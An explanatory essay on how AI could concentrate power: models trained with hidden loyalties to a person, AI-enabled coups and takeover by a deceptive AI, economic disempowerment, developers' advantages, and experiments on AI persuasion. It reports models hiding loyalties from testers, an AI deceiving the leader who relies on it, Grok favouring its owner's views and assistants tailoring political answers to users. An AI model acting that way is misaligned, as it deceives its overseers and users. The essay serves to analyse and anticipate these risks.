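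A product already in use has behaved similarly, apparently without any plot. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended. The case shows that a widely used model can favour its owner without users being told. It is weaker evidence about secret loyalties in the strict sense, which someone must create deliberately and which are meant to survive inspection.

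Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), thinks developers can already train a model to be loyal to a chosen person, or nearly can. He expects catastrophic harm to become possible once AI can automate AI research. He is least sure that such a loyalty could stay hidden, because a developer can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it any private channel of communication. He argues that a secret loyalty should be easier to catch than a harmful goal that arises by accident in training, because testers can list the people most likely to be behind it (he counts perhaps 25 high-priority candidates), while nobody can list all the goals a model might acquire by accident.

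The rest of the argument is projection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that their risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind. No army has replaced its soldiers with robots. The 80,000 Hours guide cites forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon would still be far from an automated army.

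### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that everyone has labour to sell and nobody can confiscate it. Employers and governments have to offer something in return for it. If AI could do all economically valuable work, most people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

If AI companies replaced people as the main source of tax revenue, governments would have less selfish reason to look after their people. A state that raises nine-tenths of its money from people's wages and spending loses revenue when they are too ill to work, badly educated or on strike. If AI companies paid that share instead, a general strike would barely affect the budget, while one large company could do great damage by threatening to leave. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the intelligence curse, in essays that the 80,000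 Hours guide cites. Forethought's researchers compare it to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to their people.

Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours what politics in the United States might then look like. In this scenario, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that belong to large technology companies and are biased in those companies' favour. Voters have no jobs and support whoever offers the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment. Most people are getting richer, and no one has had to seize power by force.

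The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still depends on a working population. Pensioners have little labour to withhold, yet governments seek their support because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has ever existed in which almost all citizens were economically unnecessary, so neither example settles whether votes alone would protect people in that position.

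In a more extreme version, one country or company becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and AI developers could eventually collect a large part of that. But 80,000 Hours lists demanding conditions for outgrowing everyone else. The country or company would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. No country produces much more than a quarter of world output today.

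### AI that does what its operators want

Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Solving it would not prevent any of these outcomes. An aligned model could serve one person as faithfully as it could serve a whole country, and a robot army is more useful to an ambitious president if it reliably follows orders. Filan pointed out to Davidson on AXRP that alignment researchers hope to create the technology that would make such a coup possible.

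The danger can exist even if alignment fails. Forethought's researchers consider a leader who wrongly believes that an AI system is loyal. That leader might still use it to stage a successful coup and only later lose power to the AI. Obvious misalignment would offer better protection, because few plotters would arm a system they knew was unreliable.

### Objections and replies

Filan saw some hope that fear of misaligned AI would deter plotters. A company head who trained a secret loyalty into an AI system would have learned that it can hide its aims, and ought to wonder whether it was hiding others. Even a 1 in 20 chance of that might be enough to dissuade someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied on AXRP that knowing a model can deceive people is different from having reason to think it will, and that the company would have more sophisticated tests than any outsider. He conceded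 that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the army faster than other companies did, which would give anyone who feared misalignment a reason to hold back. This protects the public only from people who have that fear, and Davidson expects companies to deploy their systems widely anyway.

A coup by a company would be hard for other reasons. Armies are likely to use hundreds of different AI systems, and Davidson thinks it may be very difficult for one developer to gain hidden control of enough of them. A new testing method might also expose a secret loyalty years after the company installed it. There are few precedents, and the best known is the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country. A president who openly demands obedient systems runs no risk of exposure, so that route is easier in one important respect.

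Much of the dispute is about whether AI research will become self-accelerating. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI systems, each improvement would speed up the next, and the leading developer might pull far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the point that when the growth rate keeps rising, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same path. If output doubled every year, a company six months behind the leader would always have about 70 per cent of the leader's output. But if successive doublings took twelve months, six months, three months and six weeks, the leader would have four times its original output after 18 months, while a follower six months behind would have twice. Four and a half months later, the leader would have 16 times its original output and the follower little more than three.

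80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback might be weak. If it is, exclusive access would matter much less, and outsiders would have better tools for finding secret loyalties. But the economic argument would still apply, and so would the worry about a robot army that openly obeys a president, because both depend on AI replacing people and neither requires one developer to be far ahead.

Competition between developers offers similar protection. Two independent companies could test each other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system shut down the other's. Banerjee values such cross-checks, but thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others, so the size of that lead matters a great deal. Competition is also a weaker defence against governments. Davidson told AXRP that a few rival companies might struggle to resist a president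 who demanded AI without safeguards. If one refused, the president could turn to another.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment", and anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available ways of correcting a concentration of power would fail. Some of these are strong. Most politicians, judges, generals and rival executives would lose if a small group took over, and they have power of their own that they could use to stop it. 80,000 Hours replies in its guide that events may move too fast for them, and that people seeking power could use epistemic interference, which means weakening others' ability to understand what is happening and to organise in response. It acknowledges that this is the least studied part of its case. It also warns that some remedies could backfire, since officials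 who gain more control over AI companies may find it easier to seize power themselves.

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He explained it by imagining a 40 per cent chance that a leader attempts something flagrantly wrong and a 40 per cent chance that the attempt works, which together give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether to add the chance of a company coup to that of a presidential one, which would raise the total.

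## What gives AI developers their lead

Frontier developers' strength mostly doesn't depend on personal data, so limits on such data would do little to weaken them. Developers train their models on text that includes some information about identifiable people, but detailed records of individuals do little to improve a model's ability to write software or do research. Compute and research matter more. Personal data become valuable mainly when a company that already has a capable model wants to keep its users or sell advertising.

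### Data in the life of a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Much of this text is personal, such as forum posts and blog entries about illnesses and divorces. But developers use it differently from advertisers. An advertiser looking for a runner with a sore knee needs that runner's records, whereas a language model learns about sore knees from thousands of writers and would be about as good if any one of them were left out.

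Outsiders can rarely tell how much personal information a developer used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires before it calls a system open source. Fuller disclosure is possible, since a Swiss public consortium has published the data, training code and parameters of its national model.

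Developers can replace some of the copied text. They buy licences from publishers and forums, which favours companies with money, and they use synthetic data, which AI models generate. Later in training they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the scoring system can run the program to check the repair, which requires no personal records.

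This later stage can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published figures on pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the loss was nearly identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Anthropic did not test all these models under the same settings, so small differences mean little. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever holds the most human text will have the best model.

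Developers also pay people to write and rate answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors did this work, mostly on requests that customers had typed into an earlier model. After training on this modest amount of well-chosen human judgement, a version with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that testers preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

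Users' conversations can serve a similar purpose. When a programmer accepts one of a model's changes and undoes the next, the developer can see from the record which change worked. A company with millions of users constantly collects such examples, which a newcomer lacks. This is the best argument that user data help a leader stay ahead, although a newcomer can pay programmers to produce similar examples.

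Many chatbots also store memories, which are notes about a user that the software adds to later conversations. These notes do not change the model's parameters, so they make the product more convenient for that user without making the model more capable. They may still make the user reluctant to switch to a competitor that lacks these notes.

### What the companies do with conversations

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all train models on some consumers' conversations. They differ more in how they use conversations for advertising.

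Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans to improve Claude "if you choose to allow us to", and it keeps them for five years if the user agrees. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* exempts business, government and education customers, and those who connect their own software to Claude. The word "choose" overstates the user's role. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic used to train only on the conversations of people who had turned the setting on, but in 2025 began to include everyone who had not turned it off. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions* adds that Anthropic can still train on a conversation if the user rates it or Anthropic flags it for safety reasons. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep advertisements out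 of Claude.

Google's Gemini app has a setting called Keep Activity. While it is on, Google saves chats, files and photos and can train its models on them. When a user turns it off, Google stops training on new chats unless the user sends feedback, according to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Google (2026) reserves the right to turn chats into anonymised data for improving its services whether or not Keep Activity is on. The Memory summary has a separate setting. According to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026), Google can keep a chat for up to three years if human reviewers have examined it, even if the user deletes their activity. As of June 2026, Google said it was not using Gemini chats to show advertisements, according to the same assessment.

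OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on business customers' conversations. In January 2026 it announced a test of advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid one. It planned to match advertisements to the subject of a conversation without showing the conversation to advertisers. Meta had gone further in October 2025, announcing that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who asked Meta's AI about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics. Both companies may have changed the details since.

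Zuboff's concept of behavioural surplus, the data left over once a company has provided and improved its service, fits some of these practices better than others. When Anthropic uses a coding session to make Claude better at coding, it does something close to the reinvestment that Zuboff accepts, although she would probably object to a default that many users never notice. When Meta uses a question about hiking to sell boots, it is clearly using surplus. This brings in revenue but doesn't make Meta's model any better at the work that worries 80,000 Hours.

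A developer can reach the front without long records of what people searched for, bought or liked. Anthropic has no store of such records comparable to Google's or Meta's, but on 3 December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model in a comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Meta has billions of users, but it announced what it called its first frontier model only in 2026. This suggests that personal data is not the main source of capability, since Google and Meta should otherwise be far ahead of everyone else. However, two companies are a small sample, and Meta may have fallen behind for unrelated reasons.

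### Compute and research

Anthropic reached the frontier with less compute than many people had assumed. Kaplan revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

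Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Algorithmic progress means finding methods of building or training a model that get the same result from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency had been growing about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. A rich company whose methods were three months out of date could still train a model as good as the leader's by using about 1.6 times as much compute, or about 2.4 times as much if its methods were six months out of date.

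Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute. A developer with enough compute to try a thousand ideas will usually find more good ones than a developer with enough for fifty, even if neither needs a record-breaking cluster for its final training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly lists three things that the public should be able to track, including how a company divides its compute.

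Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because some methods work better at a larger scale. Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A small developer that copied the design would gain little. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* how this dependence on scale can exaggerate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company triples its training compute in a year, and its new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as its old ones at the new scale. The company might credit its researchers with all of that improvement, although the new methods might have been only 2.5 times as efficient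 at the old scale. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small when companies compare models a few months or a year apart, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Anthropic is an interested party. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for shared limits on AI development, based partly on pretraining loss, and Anthropic would be subject to any limits the companies agreed on. A company also looks better when its success is attributed to good ideas. Ho and colleagues are not wholly independent either, since Google DeepMind paid for their work and employed two of the five authors. Still, in both accounts research plays a large part in progress.

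Anthropic's secrecy supports this. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic owed its position to chips alone, rivals would have little to learn from its research. Companies also keep secrets out of caution, so METR's experience suggests this but doesn't prove it.

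### The size of the lead

A lead can matter even if competitors are only months behind. Ho and colleagues tried to measure such gaps by combining 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave every model a capability score and every test a difficulty score on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get about half the test right, and its result should rise along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

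A single score can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test with images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. The companies could therefore be closer in overall capability than in a given skill that mattered for power.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier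 open-weight models, Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95.

Whether three months is a long time depends partly on how fast the leaders are moving. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks.

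At that rate, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a developer three months behind can, and about 3.2 times as long as one six months behind can. If the leader could handle 27-hour tasks, those developers could handle tasks of about 15 hours and eight and a half hours respectively. These figures are only illustrative, because Raschka's gaps come from a general index of test results, while METR's doubling time comes from the length of tasks. The doubling time is fairly dependable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that it moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

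Mozilla used METR's data to compare open and closed models directly. It estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla's calculation fits a slower doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. Mozilla promotes open technology, but its estimate is less favourable to open models than Raschka's figure for Kimi.

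The gap may be wider in the skills that matter most for seizing or defending power. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity and places it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Raschka warns that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so his figures provide little information about a company's exclusive access to its unreleased models.

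Overall, the evidence fits close competition among several developers better than a monopoly on capability. A lead of a few months might still be decisive for a developer whose AI had begun to speed up its own research. It is also unclear how much the followers' progress depends on the leaders, because one developer can train a model on the outputs of another's. Some followers might fall further behind if the leaders stopped offering their models to the public.

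### Clouds, customers and advertising money

A company can be powerful in the AI market without having the best model. *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that large technology companies have several advantages that reinforce one another. From around 2012, when it became clear that models improved with more data and compute, these companies used their wealth to hire researchers and buy equipment. They already had data, data centres and products through which to sell AI. A start-up that builds a good model may have to rent computers from a cloud company that competes with it, and reach customers through that company's browser or office software. Cloud companies can also add AI to software that a business already uses and raise the price.

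Their best example is Google's Chrome browser. In 2025 the American government asked a court to make Google sell Chrome, after a judge had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. OpenAI offered to buy it, apparently because it thought it needed a better way to reach users, even though ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of them. In September the judge declined to order a sale.

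Part of the report is now out of date. Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI lacked a consistent revenue stream and that profitable uses were not even on the horizon. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That figure is revenue, not profit, but it suggests that customers are willing to pay for AI.

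Competition among models is also stronger than the report may suggest, so customers who dislike one developer's prices or conditions can go to another. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March, a figure that excludes ChatGPT.

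But several of these alternatives still depend on the companies that worry AI Now. Amazon, which made the best American open-weight model, is one of the largest cloud providers. A business that downloads Kimi has escaped one developer's control, but it still needs computers to run the model and may rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Fast followers are therefore good evidence that no single developer controls the technology, but much weaker evidence against AI Now's view that a handful of companies control the infrastructure around it.

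Personal data do support that infrastructure indirectly, because Google and Meta pay for chips and data centres largely out of advertising revenue. A law that sharply reduced the value of targeted advertising would leave both companies with less to spend on AI. It would affect Microsoft and Amazon much less, since they can pay for AI out of software, shopping and cloud computing. Google could also still match advertisements to the words of a search, as it did in 2000. Limits on data might change which companies lead in AI, but they would leave the chips, the research and most of the money in place.

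## Whether companies can steer what people think and do

Zuboff and 80,000 Hours both think companies could influence people enough to gain power over them, but their arguments rest on different assumptions. Zuboff must show that a company can change what people do as well as predict it, and that personal data help it do so. A company could profit from a tiny change in behavior, but her stronger claims, about guaranteed outcomes and the loss of free will, require influence that works on most of the people a company targets.

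The argument from 80,000 Hours does not depend on personal data. Its guide describes several forms of epistemic interference. Companies and governments might hide what they are doing, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, and people with superior AI might use it to lobby or manipulate individual politicians. Biased advice works only if people rely on it and fail to notice the bias, but even a brief effect could be enough if it came at the right moment. In the guide's fictional scenario, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies, and citizens ask their AI advisers about it. Most of the advisers run on the two companies' models, and citizens hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

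### Experiments on Facebook users

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested whether Facebook could get people to vote. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, about 60 million adult users saw a reminder with a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The reminder without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

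Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through recipients' close friends, together equal to 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. They counted only users they could match to voting records, so the true total may have been higher, but the estimate for friends depends on an effect only slightly larger than chance might have produced. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, even though such messages usually have less effect when many campaigns are already urging people to vote.

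For one week in January 2012, Facebook tried to influence the feelings of 689,003 people by hiding some of their friends' emotional posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) found that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in every thousand. The effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is far too small to notice in any one person. The researchers also measured only what people wrote, and someone may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse.

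The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked its users. The researchers cited the data policy that everyone accepts when opening an account. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rules for university research. Zuboff's complaint about who gets to decide applies no matter how small the effect was.

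Academics and Meta later ran an experiment with users' consent. During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed posts in order of time instead of Meta's usual selection. After three months, they had spent much less time on the platforms and had seen different posts, but the researchers could not detect a change in how polarised the users were or how much they knew about politics. Meta's ranking of posts therefore seems to affect attention more than opinion, at least over three months. The experiment could not test what would happen if Meta changed everyone's feed at once, or measure how much years of using the platforms had already shaped people's views.

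### Advertisements matched to personality

The experiments on voting and emotion treated people much the same whatever their personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether advertisements sell more when they suit the reader's personality in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers choose people by what they had "liked", but not by personality. So the researchers used an older database that linked likes to personality tests to pick pages popular with introverts, such as one for the television series *Stargate*, and pages popular with extraverts. They then showed women in each group advertisements for a beauty retailer, some written for introverts and some for extraverts.

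Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy something when the advertisement matched their supposed personality, but the campaign led to only 390 purchases among the 3.1 million people it reached. The matched advertisements produced about 151 sales per million people reached and the mismatched ones about 98, a difference of 53. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked.

The comparison also makes matching look more useful than it would be to most advertisers, whose alternative is a general advertisement, not one written for the wrong personality. When Matz and colleagues compared a tailored advertisement for a mobile game with the company's standard one, the share of people who installed the game was 0.37 per cent with the tailored version and 0.32 per cent with the standard one. Facebook's software may also have shown different advertisements to different kinds of people, which would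 make the groups less comparable. But the researchers guessed each person's personality from a single like, and a company with a fuller record might guess better.

### From a small effect to an election result

A small average effect can still matter when a company reaches millions of people. Suppose a platform shows the 2010 voting message to 1 million people and it raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, adding 3,900 voters. If they split evenly between two candidates, the margin does not change. But if the company instead chooses 1 million people of whom 90 per cent prefer its favoured candidate, that candidate gains 3,510 votes, the opponent gains 390, and the margin moves by 3,120. If only 60 per cent prefer the candidate, the margin moves by 780.

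George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If the effect really was 0.39 points, either version of the campaign would have been enough to reverse that result. But the experiment's uncertainty is large, and in the 90 per cent case the margin could plausibly move by anything from about 460 votes to about 5,800. Most elections are much less close, and in a state decided by 100,000 votes, even a shift of 5,800 would not change the winner.

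The company could use personal data to choose whom to remind. It could send them all the same message without understanding anyone's psychology. This is a more ordinary power than the one Zuboff describes, and Facebook would not be the only organisation to have it, since many American states record voters' party affiliation and campaigns already use those records. But a campaign has to pay to reach people, whereas a platform can put a message at the top of any user's screen and doesn't have to tell anyone that only some users saw it.

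### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents were told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. For GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better when they had the information.

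The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is not statistically significant, according to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The paper originally reported that it was, which seemed to be good evidence that AI makes personal data more dangerous, but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error. The probability of seeing a difference this large by chance is about 7 per cent, not 4. The experiment was too small to show whether personal data helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

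A much larger set of experiments gives a clearer answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and the personal information they were given about the participant, so they could compare the effect of personal information on persuasion with the effects of the other factors.

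| Change | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting the best of several replies with a second model (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |

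Personal information helped least. Training and instructions matter more, and the developer controls both. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o apparently came from changes OpenAI made after the initial training. The compute figure is an estimate from the trend across models. That trend was clear when the researchers gave all the models the same later training, but not among models companies had trained in their own ways.

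To select replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. This makes a monopoly on persuasion less likely, because someone without a large computing budget could do the same. For the companies' own models, the method added only 0.63 points on average.

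The method also resembles what Zuboff describes, since it uses records of some people's reactions to predict and change the reactions of others. But it pools the records of thousands of people and needs no profile of the person in the conversation. A chatbot company has far more conversations than the researchers had, although it rarely knows whether a user's opinion has changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models at most a participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and political party, which is less than Google or Meta knows about its users. Ten years of searches and purchases might reveal a fear or a debt that a skilled persuader could exploit. But the basic information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that personal profiles are the main source of a chatbot's influence.

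The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to invent information made it no more convincing. They were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

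### AI against expert persuaders

Some of the same researchers also tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare for weeks. The AI models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test they raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children.

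Speed explains much of this. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to how many of their partner's claims were inaccurate.

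People may change how they rate an issue on a scale without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points, although it worked well at changing opinions.

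The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. As with Facebook's voting message, it seems easier to get sympathisers to act than to convert opponents. A company that wanted to influence an election might therefore gain more from finding its supporters than from arguing with everyone else, and personal data would again help it choose its audience. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and people might be harder to persuade to do something demanding or risky.

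### Why the effect may not last

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues recontacted their participants, typically ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

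People may forget arguments, hear better ones or drift back towards their friends' views. They also have to be willing to take part. The conversations about political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid the participants. Suppose a campaign can reach 1 million voters but only 1 in 100 will talk to its chatbot for that long. If each point of persuasion moved one vote in every hundred from one candidate to the other (a generous assumption), the 10,000 conversations would switch about 1,290 votes on the same day and 190 after ten months. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the campaign would gain about 2,580 votes in the margin on the same day and 380 after ten months.

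A popular assistant would have fewer of these problems, since people already choose to talk to it, often every day. Its developer could repeat an argument before the effect wore off. None of these experiments tested months of repeated conversation, so they don't show whether the effect would build up or people would learn to ignore the arguments.

In a real campaign, opponents can also reply, so voters usually hear both sides, whereas the participants heard only one from their AI partner. The effects of two equally good chatbots arguing opposite sides might largely cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues point out that the companies supplying the chatbots would still have considerable power. A developer could train its models to argue well for one position and refuse to argue for the other, even if both campaigns had paid for the same access.

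### Advice from a biased assistant

People who use an AI adviser may not know that anyone is trying to persuade them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. This experiment is closer than a debate to the situation people fear with biased advisers. But the survey came straight after the writing, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

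Commercial assistants already give different political answers to different people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in their stated politics and asked the same questions about subjects such as abortion and climate change. On contested issues, GPT consistently adapted to the user's views. Gemma, a Google model, almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without agreeing with them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

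The audit measured the assistants' answers, not their effect on users. Telling users what they want to hear is also different from favouring the assistant's developer, and may even make that harder, because an assistant that agrees with everyone cannot lead them all to the same conclusion. But the audit does show why bias could be hard to see. Someone who asks a chatbot a question does not know what it told other people, whereas a newspaper's readers can all read the same editorial.

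Knowing about a bias helps people resist it. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if they had first read that it was biased against their party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation also gave people some protection. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not had this effect, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues, so people may also need to know what the AI is being used to do.

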